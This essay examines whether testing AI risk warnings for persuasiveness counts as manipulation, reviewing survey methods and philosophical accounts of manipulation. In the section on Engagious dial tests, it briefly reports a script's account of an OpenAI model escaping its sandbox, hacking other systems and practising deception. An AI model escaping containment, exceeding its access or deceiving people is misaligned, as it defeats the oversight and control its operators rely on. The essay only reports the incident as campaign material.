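# Is it manipulative to choose AI risk warnings by testing which ones persuade?

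## How AI risk messages are tested

Message testing means showing different messages to a sample of people and choosing among them based on how the sample responds. Political campaigns, advertisers and public-health agencies have long relied on it. In recent years, organisations that warn about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) have also begun using survey panels and focus groups to learn which of their warnings people respond to.

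Suppose a group wants voters to support stricter rules for AI companies. It tests three warnings on a thousand people, one about AI systems escaping human control and killing everyone, one about lost jobs, and one about chatbots that endanger children. The group thinks all three are true, but the warning about children moves people most, so it builds its campaign on that one. Some people would call this ordinary good communication. Others would call it manipulation, even if every word of the campaign is true.

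The meaning of a finding that one warning "moved" people most depends on what the group measured. The group may have asked people which sentence they preferred, watched their reactions as they listened, compared their opinions with those of people who saw no warning, or checked whether they had understood the message. A message can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

The warnings fall into two broad groups. Some concern existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Others concern proximate harms, which people meet now or expect soon, such as lost jobs or chatbots that endanger children. There is still little research on which of these the public responds to. Manifund's *Common Signals* asks donors for up to $58,000 for a pilot that would test messages, and trust in different messengers, on about 2,000 American adults.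 It argues that the pilot is needed because the people who explain AI to the public work mostly from instinct.

### The main methods

In maximum difference scaling (MaxDiff), respondents see a handful of messages, pick the most and least compelling, and repeat this with different handfuls. After enough rounds, the researcher can rank the messages by how often people picked each one as best or worst. Forcing a choice avoids a problem with ordinary ratings, where many people give almost everything the top score. Clearer Thinking, for instance, asked participants to rate their concern about each of 16 possible problems with AI from 0 (not at all concerned) to 4 (extremely concerned). A very worried person could answer 4 every time, but with MaxDiff they would have to choose which problems concerned them most and least.

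MaxDiff measures which messages on a list people find more compelling, but not how much the messages concern them. Someone who finds three messages very alarming and a fourth slightly less so must pick the fourth as least compelling. Someone who finds all four dull must still pick one as most compelling. These two people can give identical answers. The results also cannot show that any message changed anyone's mind.

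In a dial test, members of a focus group listen to a script and turn dials to record their reactions from moment to moment. Researchers can then see at which sentence a particular group lost interest or grew alarmed. For *UK Compass*, a report on British voters and AI, respondents rated the persuasiveness of five policy messages in real time. The strongest messages identified who is responsible, what choice those people are making, what is at stake and what should happen next.

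Focus groups are small, so a dial test gives no reliable estimate of what a whole population thinks. The order of the script also affects the readings. People rate a sentence in the fourth minute after hearing three minutes of argument, and they might rate the same sentence much lower on its own. A high reading during the script is also no evidence of what the listener will think a week later.

A randomized message experiment comes closest to measuring persuasion in the strict sense. The researcher randomly assigns people to different messages or to none, then asks everyone the same questions. Random assignment makes the groups alike in other respects, so the researcher can attribute differences in their later views to the message. Political scientists at the University of Zurich used this design in three online experiments on how people think about AI risk, with more than 10,000 participants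 in the United States and Britain. According to Neuroscience News, some participants saw headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, others read about present threats such as discrimination, and another group read about the benefits of AI. The team found that people distinguish clearly between abstract scenarios and tangible problems and take the tangible ones especially seriously.

Unlike a simple before-and-after question, this method uses a comparison group. Noah Wilson tested short explanatory articles on AI risk in a pilot with about 100 participants. Wilson reports that 52% became moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks after a three-minute read about superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans), and that support for federal regulation rose moderately or strongly among 56%. Those figures rely on readers' own reports of how their views changed, and readers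 of an article about danger can guess which answer its author hopes for. An experimenter could give a second group an unrelated article to see how many people report a rise anyway.

Randomized experiments need many participants, which helps explain why campaigners often use other methods. Suppose 500 people read a message about jobs and 60% of them then support regulation, compared with 54% of another 500 who read nothing. The apparent effect is six percentage points, but the margin of error on that difference is also about six points, so the true effect could be anywhere from roughly zero to twelve. Reducing the margin to two points would require about 4,900 people in each group, or more than 88,000 people to compare 18 messages. A MaxDiff survey can rank 18 messages with about a thousand people.

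Commercial firms nevertheless sell randomized tests to campaigns as a standard product. Grow Progress' *Be a Stronger, Data-Informed Marketer* contrasts the company's randomized trials with polls that take what people say they think or like at face value. The company's software also drafts sample messages using a persuasion tactic and an emotional hook chosen by the customer, who can then test the messages in the same product.

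A large randomized experiment can show that a message changes people's answers on a questionnaire, but that change may fade or have no effect on what they do. The experiment also doesn't show whether the change brought people closer to the truth. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, which reports one experiment, recommends vivid stories, particularly ones that put a human face on the danger. The paper adds that vividness can go too far, as the television series *Chernobyl* may have done for nuclear power, and it takes no position on whether raising concern is desirable. The experiment could not have settled that question. If the outcome measured is concern, a message that makes people more worried than the evidence warrants will score better than one that makes them as worried as they should be.

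A comprehension test scores a message by whether people understand it, so a reader who accurately states what the message claims but rejects it still counts as a success. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) includes an experiment that comes close to this. The institute, an American nonprofit that studies how to explain social issues, recruited 250 people through the online service Prolific and paid them $2.50 each. The participants first defined AI in their own words, then answered nine questions, on a seven-point scale, meant to measure their understanding. After some unrelated questions to distract them, each person read one of five randomly assigned definitions of AI. All five described AI as a way of finding patterns in large amounts of data and differed slightly in structure or wording.

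Self-rating scales measure how well people think they understand a message. A stricter test would use questions with right and wrong answers, but it still cannot show whether readers care about what they have understood. Somebody also has to decide beforehand which answers are correct, which is easy enough for a definition of AI but much harder for a claim about the chance of human extinction, on which experts disagree.

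### The Seismic study

People who write about AI risk often cite one MaxDiff study. The organisers of Common Signals cite it, and safetosay-ai, a website that gives advice on AI messages, lists it first among its sources. Three organisations produced the study: the Seismic Foundation, which works to raise public concern about AI; the campaign agency Blue State; and the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank.

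In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) set out to find which messages would make people most likely to act on AI risk, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, scientists and company heads have warned repeatedly that AI could cause human extinction. Newspapers have covered the warnings widely, but no mass movement for regulation has followed. The researchers did not mean to belittle existential risk, and they say they are unusual in having been moved to act by early warnings of mortal danger.

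The researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health, and weapons of mass destruction. They kept the messages as similar in length as they could to make the comparison fair. Some messages stated a risk directly, while others appealed to consensus or told a small story. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they tested the messages on 1,063 people across the United States, recruited through five online panels with demographic quotas. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four messages chosen at random. The researchers weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education, and vote in the 2024 presidential election.

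The scoring is easiest to follow with numbers. In all, the survey produced 1,063 × 15 × 4 = 63,780 showings of a message. Divided among 18 messages, that makes about 3,540 showings each, or a little over three for every respondent. The simplest MaxDiff score, before any weighting, is

score = (times picked best − times picked worst) ÷ times shown.

Suppose people picked a message as best 1,200 times and as worst 600 times (these figures are invented). Its score would be (1,200 − 600) ÷ 3,540, or about +0.17. A message with 500 best picks and 1,300 worst picks would score about −0.23. The highest possible score is +1, for a message people chose as best every time they saw it, and the lowest is −1. A message scores zero if people picked it as best and as worst equally often, which is also how Trippenbach and colleagues interpret zero.

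Messages about jobs ranked first. Those about children also did very well, and the results of the three messages on that theme varied least, so it depended least on the exact wording. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest results. People more often picked messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as least persuasive, and existential risk had the lowest score of the six themes.

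Chance is unlikely to explain large gaps in such a ranking. With the invented figures above, the standard error of a score would be between 0.01 and 0.02, depending on how consistently each person chose across questions, and weighting would increase it slightly. A gap of 0.1 between two messages would be much larger than that, but it is harder to establish what the picks mean.

The scores show only that people preferred some messages on the list to others. Every question produces one best pick and one worst pick, which cancel out across the list, so the average score is always about zero. Some messages must score below zero even if respondents found all 18 convincing. If the researchers had replaced the three messages on existential risk with three statements about the weather, the messages on jobs and children would probably have scored a little higher without being any more convincing.

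Polls that ask about each danger separately show that a danger ranked last on a MaxDiff list can still worry most of the public. Trippenbach and colleagues note that in various polls around 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI, and that this share has held steady. In Seismic's own June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, 57% were concerned about jobs and 60% about the effect of AI on relationships. The questions differ, so the percentages are not exactly comparable.

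Each theme's score is also an average over just three sentences. One of the mental health messages was a one-sentence story: "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Respondents disliked it so much that it pulled the whole theme down, and without it the theme averages zero. Since one sentence can change a theme's score that much, three sentences are weak evidence about how extinction messages perform in general. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they could try only a few of the many possible wordings. They still conclude that theme matters more than tactic, because messages about jobs and children did well however they were phrased.

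The study's results vary more by age and background than its abstract suggests. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, but it came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. The abstract calls it the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", and the think tank's own summary page, Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete*, repeats the phrase. People aged 25 to 34 responded most strongly to inequality, and those aged 35 to 44 paid more attention to mental health. Messages about weapons appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. People aged 65 and over with adult children responded most strongly to messages about jobs and children.

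The study had no control group. Every respondent chose among messages from across the list, so the researchers could not compare them with people who saw no message or only one. The study therefore cannot show that the message about jobs made anyone more worried about jobs or more favourable to regulation. It also asked people to judge messages, and people are not always good judges of what will get them to act. A theme they rank as the most compelling can still lead few of them to sign a petition. In Seismic's focus groups, participants cared a great deal about jobs but seldom connected the threat to their own job with politics, and many thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position.

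A randomized trial could address that gap directly. According to safetosay-ai, the research group Social Change Lab ran one in Britain in March 2026, with 3,467 people, to find out which descriptions of AI harm change people's willingness to act as well as their concern. The site summarizes the lesson as a difference between salience and mobilization, meaning that people may be very aware of a danger and still do nothing about it. This second-hand summary is only one line long and gives little information about which themes won. If the summary is accurate, it is a reason not to assume that the message that wins a MaxDiff survey will bring people into a campaign.

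A MaxDiff score also does not show why people chose as they did. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with a danger that has no connection to their own lives. They acknowledge that they took these explanations from research on other subjects and have no direct experimental evidence for them in the case of AI. Respondents would show the same preferences if they had thought about the matter and judged extinction less likely than unemployment. The difference matters to the charge of manipulation because people who judge how likely something is are responding to reasons in a way that people who avoid thinking about death are not.

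Respondents in the Seismic study say which message is most compelling, and the score counts their picks. Two messages with the same number of picks get the same score, whether or not both are true. An accuracy filter, meaning a rule that only true and not misleading messages may enter the test, therefore has to be applied before the survey begins. The same holds for any test that scores liking, concern or agreement. Based on their results, Trippenbach and colleagues advise campaigners to begin with proximate harms. They support this advice with the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily an example comes to mind.

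### The Engagious dial tests

Nine months after the Seismic survey, another team tried a different approach to existential risk. It put proximate harms and catastrophe into a single script and worked on the passage between them. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of dial tests, the first on 28 and 29 July and the second on 13 and 20 August 2026. The American research firm ran them with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. The script that worked with all of them followed a fixed order:

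1. Current problems: jobs, data centers, harm to children, dehumanization and privacy.
2. Emerging problems: the Hugging Face incident, in which, as the script told it, an OpenAI model escaped its "sandbox" (the closed environment meant to contain it), hacked others and practised deception.
3. Future problems: people who use AI to cause catastrophe or to gain control over others, and AI that threatens humans all by itself.
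4. Government action: six specific policies, offered as necessary because the leading companies do not take safety seriously.

The policies were government testing of AI systems, a duty on AI labs to report worrying incidents, a "kill switch" for use in a crisis, tighter export controls on AI chips, freedom for states to pass safety laws if Congress does nothing, and more say for citizens over data centers.

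Engagious's researchers had planned the order, supposing that they should first address worries people already had and then use the credibility this earned to introduce catastrophic risk. In July the second half of that plan failed. The script used warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run companies that build AI, as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Participants supported the six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

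The Hugging Face incident, an attack on a company that hosts AI models, took place in July 2026, and its full extent became known between the two rounds. In the August round, the researchers replaced the executives' warnings with a plain-language account of the incident. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a sizable persuasive effect. What participants, including conservatives, had earlier taken for conjecture or fearmongering now seemed a real possibility to them.

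The August groups listened to a warning about catastrophe once it cited a recent event, so the Seismic ranking, which put existential risk at the bottom, need not mean that the public will reject such warnings in every form. Trippenbach and colleagues had attributed the weakness of extinction messages partly to the lack of any precedent in people's experience, and a real incident partly supplies one. The change also replaced the word of three well-known men, used in the July script, with an event that listeners can weigh as evidence. One hacking incident is still a long way from human extinction, though, and the step between them needs its own argument.

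It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the incident, because the researchers changed other parts of the script in the same weeks. They dropped the claim that AI is making people dumber, which had done poorly because users did not think it applied to them, and added the claim that AI is dehumanizing, which scored much better. They also added an open acknowledgment that AI risk sounds like science fiction or Hollywood, and participants in the second round began to mention *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Terminator*. Comparing two rounds of focus groups cannot separate the effects of these changes, but a randomized experiment using two scripts that differ only in the incident would. Engagious's summary gives neither the size of the groups nor the dial scores, so outside readers must rely on the firm's account of how large the effect was.

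Some other findings concern the limits of agreement. Conservatives accepted government regulation grudgingly, and because they distrust bureaucracy, they preferred specific measures to the general idea of "more regulation". Some conservative men worried that China would not restrain itself if the United States did, and most of those men favoured a binding international agreement. Liberals liked the specific measures too, but some expected companies to flout them or government to enforce them badly, and one woman asked who would regulate the regulators.

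Engagious also played participants an opposing, "techno-optimistic" script. Participants did not believe its promises about health, food and the economy, or see AI as an endlessly patient tutor for children. The firm concludes that the script contained many weak arguments. This result may apply to the case for fast AI development in general, or only to this script. An AI company's strategists might have written a stronger one after two rounds of testing.

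Engagious does not name the client who commissioned the work. This was probably normal for the participants, since many focus groups are run without telling people who is paying. But knowing the client would help anyone judging the method to tell whether the purpose was to inform a debate or to win a particular vote.

### Palisade's test sessions

Palisade Research, an American nonprofit, used test audiences differently. It studies the risks of AI systems that can act on their own and explains those risks to policymakers and the public. In 2025 its staff held roughly 65 sessions with small groups. Some participants were locals, mostly college students, who came to the office. Palisade found others through survey sites and met them by video call. It paid them for their time.

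In each session, the staff tried to explain the state of AI as they understood it. They usually brought particular points to get across or a metaphor to try. They listened for what people misunderstood, where they got confused and what they asked next, then revised the explanation and tried it on new people. Early sessions were loosely structured conversations. In later ones, the staff often gave a presentation they had worked out almost sentence by sentence.

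By about the fifteenth session, they had a good idea of which points listeners needed to understand before the next would make sense. After that, they usually found that keeping to the plan cleared up people's confusion faster than departing from it. They kept the groups small so that anyone could interrupt with a question or objection. In around three of the 65 sessions, they brought back people who had shown special interest and let their questions guide the discussion.

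Palisade changed its explanation in response to participants' questions and mistakes, rather than rankings or dial ratings. If one group after another asked why nobody could simply switch off a dangerous system, a team using Palisade's method would conclude that its explanation was incomplete and try to add what was missing. A team using a MaxDiff survey would never see the question, because respondents can only choose among finished sentences. In this respect, Palisade's sessions resemble a comprehension test, although Palisade gave no marks for right answers.

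The resemblance is incomplete because, besides making itself clear, Palisade wanted to learn what people already believed about AI and what kinds of evidence surprised them, so that it could make videos and similar material that correct common misconceptions. Its staff had a view of the danger and wanted to convey it, and they do not describe the sessions as a neutral service that gives people information and lets them follow their own curiosity. Palisade also arranged test audiences for the AI Futures Project, which wanted reactions to drafts of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, before publishing it.

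A presenter who explains the same subject 65 times will learn what makes people understand it and what makes them agree. The two often go together and are hard to tell apart in conversation. If Palisade's staff had recorded separately whether participants could restate the argument and whether they accepted it, an outsider could check which explanations were kept because they were clearer. Without such a record, the best evidence that Palisade was looking for misunderstanding is that the sessions gave participants a chance to say when they thought the presenter was wrong.

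## The charge that choosing words by their effect is manipulative

People usually accuse a campaign of manipulation for lying or hiding something. A group can answer both complaints if it tests only true warnings and says openly that it tests them. It is harder to defend why it chose one true warning over another. The group imagined earlier built its campaign on the warning about chatbots and children because that one moved its panel most. It would have campaigned on lost jobs if the panel had responded more to those. It never asked which warning gave people the best grounds for supporting stricter rules, and on one philosophical view that omission is enough to make the campaign manipulative.

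True statements may still manipulate, as two medical examples in the philosopher Moti Gorin's *Reasons and the Wrongness of Manipulation* illustrate. In one, a researcher who needs terminally ill patients for a drug trial truthfully warns them of serious side effects and tells them that the new drug extends life for twice as long as the standard one. He leaves out that this means two months instead of one, an omission he could fix by disclosing the figure. In the other, a doctor knows that patients accept an operation more readily when they hear that 90% survive it than when they hear that 10% do not, and she uses the wording that favours the choice she wants. Her patient has all the information, because each figure implies the other, but Gorin still thinks she manipulates the patient. If he is right, the fault lies in how she chose between two accurate sentences, and a campaign makes the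 same kind of choice when it tests its messages.

### The indifference account

In *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024), Michael Klenk, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, offers the indifference view as a general account of that fault. On this view, someone manipulates other people by trying to bring about some effect in them with a method that was not chosen to show them their reasons.

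The influence must have a purpose, but nobody needs to have a conscious plan. Klenk's example is a website that makes subscriptions hard to cancel. Its design functions to lock customers in, whether or not any designer intended this. This matters for organisations, where one person may write the messages, another run the survey and a third buy the advertising, without any of them intending to manipulate anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes an algorithm that tries out variations of an online platform and keeps those that increase some behaviour, such as voting for a certain candidate. The algorithm could easily end up with forms of influence that people would call manipulation if a human had chosen them. A campaign that runs whichever messages its panel scores highest follows much the same procedure.

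The influencer must also choose the method because it works. That alone is not a fault, since honest advocates want to succeed too. Klenk used to describe manipulators' indifference as "carelessness", but found that the word suggested laziness, whereas many manipulators plan in great detail. Someone can survey a thousand people very carefully and still be indifferent in Klenk's sense.

In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk argues that effective influence is manipulative when showing people their reasons plays no decisive part in the choice of method. A method shows people their reasons if it makes them more likely to do what those reasons support, and to do it because they recognise them. An argument can do this, but so can a picture or a display of emotion. A photograph of a flooded street, for example, may help someone grasp what a flood warning means. Message testing is therefore not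 manipulative just because emotional messages tend to win.

Publishing the tests does not answer the charge either. Klenk argues in *(Online) Manipulation* that manipulation need not be hidden, because the target of a guilt trip often knows what is going on and gives in anyway. An organisation that publishes its test results, as the Seismic Foundation did, has been honest about its method but may still have chosen its words without regard to whether they show anyone a reason.

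The account's most surprising verdict concerns a politician whom Gorin invented. In Klenk's version, she does not care about the environment, but she finds that her voters do and that they listen to argument. She gives them good arguments for protecting it and wins the election. The voters have accepted good arguments for a true conclusion, as reasonable people should. Klenk still counts her as a manipulator, since she used argument only because it was the way to win.

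Gorin's own explanation is that manipulation fails to track reasons. An honest persuader who notices that her argument is unsound will normally stop, even if the listener has missed the mistake and is agreeing, while someone who wants only the agreement has no motive to stop. Manipulated people may still end up doing what they have good reason to do, but Gorin attributes this to "normative luck", because those reasons did not guide the process that led them there.

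Unlike the politician, people who warn about AI believe their conclusion. But Gorin also has a category for sincere manipulators, which he calls paternalistic manipulation. The doctor may think the operation is best for her patient, and she would stop steering the patient towards it if she learned that it would do harm. Her goal therefore responds to reasons, but her wording doesn't, because she picked it only for its effect. Similarly, a campaigner may be willing to give up the cause if he became convinced that AI was safe, but still keep a slogan after learning that it works by confusing people.

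Claudia Mills made a related argument about politics in "Politics and Manipulation" (1995). She described manipulation as knowingly offering people bad reasons disguised as good ones. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, she added that a manipulator is interested in reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers". Gorin points out that the second description can fit someone whom the first doesn't. Someone who cares only about a reason's effect will use a good reason whenever it works better than a bad one, and then has nothing to disguise. A campaign that made only true and relevant statements could therefore choose them for their effect without meeting Mills's definition. It would come much closer to the definition if its staff knew that a message worked because people drew the wrong conclusion from it.

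It is usually hard to show that a speaker is indifferent to reasons, because that requires knowing what the speaker would have said in other circumstances. But a group that tests messages and agrees to run whichever scores highest has committed in advance to running the winner even if it gives people no reason at all. The charge of manipulation is therefore easier to bring against such a group than against an ordinary speaker, who has mixed motives and leaves no record of them.

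### Three selection rules

How well the charge fits a campaign depends on the rule the campaign uses to choose the winning message. Suppose a group wants support for stricter AI laws and tests three messages about jobs. Everything in the table is invented, including the facts in the messages.

| Message | True and not misleading? | Rise in support | Readers who restate it correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
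| "AI will take your job within a year." | No | 9 points | 75% |
| "Maria translated contracts for twelve years. In March her agency replaced her with AI." | Yes | 7 points | 70% |
| "One employer in 20 has cut staff because of AI, and most of those expect to cut more." | Yes | 3 points | 85% |

Under a persuasion rule, the group keeps the most persuasive message, so it tells people they will lose their jobs within a year. Under a filtered rule, it keeps the most persuasive message that passes an accuracy filter, which is Maria's story. Under a comprehension rule, it keeps the message people understand best, the one about employers.

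As a first idea for applying his account, Klenk suggests comparing the method someone chose with the one they would have chosen if their aim had been to reveal reasons. A group with that aim might choose the message about employers, which shows readers roughly how large the problem is. It might also add Maria's story to show what the figure means for one person. It would not use the claim that everyone's job will go within a year.

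The persuasion rule does badly in this comparison, since the group keeps a misleading message because it raised support by nine points. Even if the message about employers had won, the group would have chosen it for its score, and would resemble Gorin's politician. A defender might reply that people respond mainly to good reasons, so a high score is a sign of a good reason. Klenk considers a similar case, in which a trickster discovers that voters are rational and fully informed, and switches to tactics that suit them. Klenk thinks the trickster would still be acting manipulatively, because he would care only about what worked. So if the defender were right, the audience would hear better messages, but the group's motive would be no better.

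Under the filtered rule, the group's reason for preferring Maria's story depends on which message it is compared with. The group preferred it to the claim about losing your job within a year because that claim was misleading, and to the message about employers because the story raised support by four more points. The group uses accuracy to rule messages out and persuasiveness to choose among the rest, much as a company might consider only licensed drivers and then hire the cheapest.

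A message can also pass an accuracy filter without giving a reason. "AI never sleeps" is true and misleads nobody, but it gives no grounds for any particular law, and the filtered rule would still select it if it scored highest. Klenk states two conditions that influence must meet to avoid being manipulative, and an accuracy filter guarantees neither. The first is that the influencer would have chosen a different method if the one used had not revealed reasons, and the second is that any method the influencer chose would have revealed reasons.

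A stricter filter could come close to securing both. The group could test only messages that state a reason it accepts itself, with enough context for readers to judge how strong the reason is. This would exclude "AI never sleeps" before the test began. The group would still choose among the remaining messages by how well they persuade.

The comprehension rule is closest to what Klenk asks for, because the group chooses messages by whether people understand them. But people can fully understand a message that is false or gives no reason, so the group also needs to filter out such messages. Testing recall is not enough, because someone who can repeat that one employer in 20 has cut staff may not know why this is relevant to stricter laws. The group would test understanding better by asking people what grounds the message gives, how common the problem is and what would count against the conclusion.

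The group's motive matters here too. If it tests understanding only because people who understand its messages tend to agree with them, it is again like Gorin's politician. A case like the one in the table, where the clearest message persuades least, could give an outsider some evidence of the motive. A group that keeps the message about employers gives up the four extra points of support that Maria's story would have brought. If the group drops that message, it was treating understanding only as a means to agreement.

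### The advice to use the availability heuristic

The Seismic study is a real test case because Trippenbach and colleagues say why they expect certain stories to work. They discuss Adam Raine, a teenager whose suicide after conversations with an AI chatbot led to a lawsuit and wide press coverage. According to their data, there were almost no online searches for "AI regulation" until such stories became prominent in late August 2025.

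They explain the reaction partly by the availability heuristic. They write that people believe deaths like Raine's are more common than they may be because such an example comes easily to mind. They conclude that vivid stories of present harm are relevant to making AI more important to the public "regardless of how common they may be". Later they say that "we must use" this heuristic, together with the self-reference effect, people's tendency to remember information better when they can relate it to themselves.

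A campaign could follow this advice without saying anything false, for example by accurately reporting one death. But Trippenbach and colleagues count a mistake the audience is likely to make as one reason to use the story. This brings the advice closer to Mills's definition than a bare ranking of messages would, since the campaigner knows which step in the audience's thinking is faulty. The advice also fits Klenk's account, because the campaigner picks the story for how well it holds people's attention, regardless of whether it gives them an accurate idea of the danger.

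How easily people recall something is often a reasonable guide to how common it is. Someone who easily remembers many rainy days in a town is probably right that it rains there a lot. Recall is misleading when something other than frequency makes the examples memorable. A campaign that repeats one story for months makes that story easy to recall, so its audience may take the repetition as evidence that such deaths are common.

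On a more favourable reading, Trippenbach and colleagues are writing about salience, meaning how high the public ranks an issue among its problems, and even one death can be a good reason to rank an issue higher. It raises the possibility that a product children use can contribute to a child's death. Governments regulate aviation strictly even though crashes are rare, because crashes are terrible and often preventable. Parents also have a special reason to attend to dangers to their own children, so a story that makes them think of their children may draw their attention to a relevant risk.

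On this reading, someone who wanted to reveal reasons could well choose the same story, but would also want readers to know how rare such deaths are, or that nobody has reliable figures. A campaign could check its own motives by adding a sentence on frequency and testing the story again. If the score falls and the campaign deletes the sentence, it is relying on the audience's mistake. Keeping the sentence would mean accepting a less persuasive message to give a fairer picture.

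### What respect for an audience requires

Suppose a mother reads the campaign's account of the death, comes to think that such deaths happen every week, and supports a new law on chatbots. Other evidence, which she has never seen, shows that the law is good. She now holds a true belief about the law, and the law may protect her children, so it is not obvious that anyone has wronged her.

The case for this charge begins with what speakers owe their listeners. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Thomas Hill, who finds in Immanuel Kant's account of respect the idea that people should reason with others instead of manipulating them by nonrational techniques. Speakers can do this and still stir emotion, since a frightening fact may be hard to convey without frightening anyone. They also don't have to care about each listener's goals. In Klenk's example, a marketer who puts up a poster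 describing the actual benefits of a new medicine doesn't manipulate the people who walk past, even if she has no interest in them.

A speaker who respects people's reasoning must choose words partly by whether they help listeners see what supports the conclusion. Such a speaker includes a fact that weakens the message if listeners need it to decide. Like Gorin's honest persuader, the speaker also drops an argument after finding it unsound, even if it still persuades people.

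The mother could complain that the campaign made it hard for her to tell when she should change her mind. She supports the law because she thinks the deaths are more common than they are. If she learned the real number, she might stop supporting the law even though she has good reason to support it. If the law turned out to be useless, she might go on supporting it for as long as the stories kept coming. The campaign could have given her the same belief in the same way even if the law had been pointless from the start.

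She could also complain about how the campaign treated her, whatever the result. Massimo Renzo, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, argues that manipulators use a person's own capacity to decide for ends that the manipulators have set. He thinks they do this even when they pursue that person's good, because they do not leave the person free to choose whether and how to pursue it. Many people seem to share some of this view. Nudges are small changes in how a choice is presented that steer people towards better decisions, and people still argue about whether a nudge is wrongfully manipulative even when it has been shown to benefit its target.

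Sarah Buss disagrees with this reasoning. She argues that manipulation usually leaves people to make their own choices and so does not undermine their autonomy, and that much of it is harmless or even valuable, for instance in courtship. The mother's complaint also depends on what the campaign told her. If the winning message had set out the evidence for the law fairly, she would have received what an honest speaker would have given her and could have used it just as well.

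Klenk acknowledges that his account covers only acting manipulatively, not being manipulated. On his account, then, a group can act manipulatively towards people who have little to complain about. To show that a campaign wronged its audience, and not just that its staff had poor motives, a critic has to look at the messages as well as the rule used to select them.

### The teacher who keeps the lesson that works

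The main objection to the indifference account is that it counts too many people as manipulators. A mathematics teacher might teach fractions differently to two classes and keep the lesson after which more pupils pass the test. A clinic might reword its reminder letter until more patients turn up. If choosing words by their effect makes the teacher and the clinic manipulative, then calling something manipulative no longer gives us a reason to object to it.

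Klenk calls it a key challenge to identify manipulation without counting too much as manipulative, although he is writing there about which generative AI systems to class that way. In *(Online) Manipulation*, he considers the more general objection that very many ordinary sales would count as manipulative, because the seller does not aim to reveal the buyer's reasons. He accepts this result and replies that manipulative influence is not always wrong. Parents often get young children to do things without explaining why, which counts as manipulation on his account, and he suspects that it is often permissible.

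This reply defends the account but weakens the charge against message testing. If manipulation can be innocent, proving that a campaign is manipulative doesn't prove that it did anything wrong. The critic also has to argue that people owe each other reasons in political campaigns. Klenk offers some support for this, since he holds that manipulation becomes less acceptable the more capable people are of responding to reasons. Gorin similarly allows that there may be nothing wrong with manipulating a severely drunk person into giving up a gun. Adults deciding which laws to support are much better able to weigh reasons than a young child or someone that drunk.

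The teacher also has a defence of her own, because her test measures whether pupils can work with fractions, and a good test asks them to explain their steps. So she keeps the lesson that best shows pupils why the answers are right. She would be more like the campaigner if she kept the lesson that led the most pupils to say they agreed with her.

That defence does not cover everything teachers do. Pupils may learn a chant that lets them divide fractions without knowing why it works. On Klenk's account, a teacher who kept the chant because it raised marks would be a manipulator. Most people would call her a poor teacher at worst, so the account does seem too broad here.

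A group that chooses warnings by how well people understand them can answer the charge of manipulation about as well as a teacher can. Its defense is strong if it tests whether people grasp the reasons and keeps the clearest message even when another would win more support. Palisade did something similar when it regularly revised explanations that confused its listeners.

The filtered rule avoids the charge only in part if the filter checks only accuracy. The filter keeps out false statements, but the group can still choose a true story that misleads people about how often such events happen, if only through their own habits of thought, over a version that corrects the mistake. If the filter also requires reasons and context, the group then picks the more gripping of two fair explanations, as a good teacher might. A message that mentions Raine's death could pass such a filter, provided it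 also includes what is known about how often such deaths occur.

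## The defence that testing true messages is part of explaining well

A campaign's staff could accept everything Klenk says about their motives and still deny that they manipulate anyone. They believe AI is dangerous, they say so openly, and they test no false or misleading messages. On this defence, listeners have a complaint only if someone tries to lead them into a mistake. A campaigner who picks the more gripping of two true warnings is trying to bring people closer to what he believes is true.

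### The trickery account

The defence rests on a family of theories that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups as the trickery account. On this account, a manipulator tricks people into a faulty mental state, which can be a false belief, as in deception, or something else, such as an emotion that doesn't fit the situation.

In his influential 1996 paper "Manipulative Actions", the philosopher Robert Noggle pictures a manipulator adjusting levers in another person's mind. The levers are belief, desire and emotion, and each has an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true and relevant. Desires should follow what people believe they have reason to do, and emotions should draw their attention to what matters most. Manipulators try to move a lever away from its ideal setting.

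People disagree about what the ideal settings are, so Noggle has to say whose opinion counts. The philosopher Micha Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, reconstructs his answer. Noggle doubts that there is an objective standard for emotions, because reasonable people often disagree about whether something calls for hope or worry. He also rejects the target's own ideals as the standard, because influencers who don't know those ideals could never tell whether they were manipulating. That leaves the influencer's ideals. With A for the influencer and R for the recipient, the account comes to this:

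A manipulates R if and only if A intentionally makes R's beliefs, desires or emotions further from what A considers ideal for R than they would otherwise be.

Lying has a similar structure. Whether someone is lying depends on what that person believes, so an honest mistake is not a lie.

Suppose a campaigner believes that AI may well kill everyone, and his neighbour has never thought about it. He shows her a message that has passed a check for accuracy. She learns something true and becomes afraid, and he thinks fear is the right response. By his standards, her beliefs and emotions are now closer to ideal, so on Noggle's account he has not manipulated her, even though he chose the message because it scored highest in a survey.

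On Noggle's account, influence that works through feeling need not be manipulative. *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, by the philosopher Anne Barnhill, explains that he separates manipulation from "non-rational counseling", which brings people closer to the ideal without argument. His example is a vivid description of the plight of starving children in Rwanda. Similarly, graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking do not seem obviously manipulative, even to viewers who learn nothing new from them.

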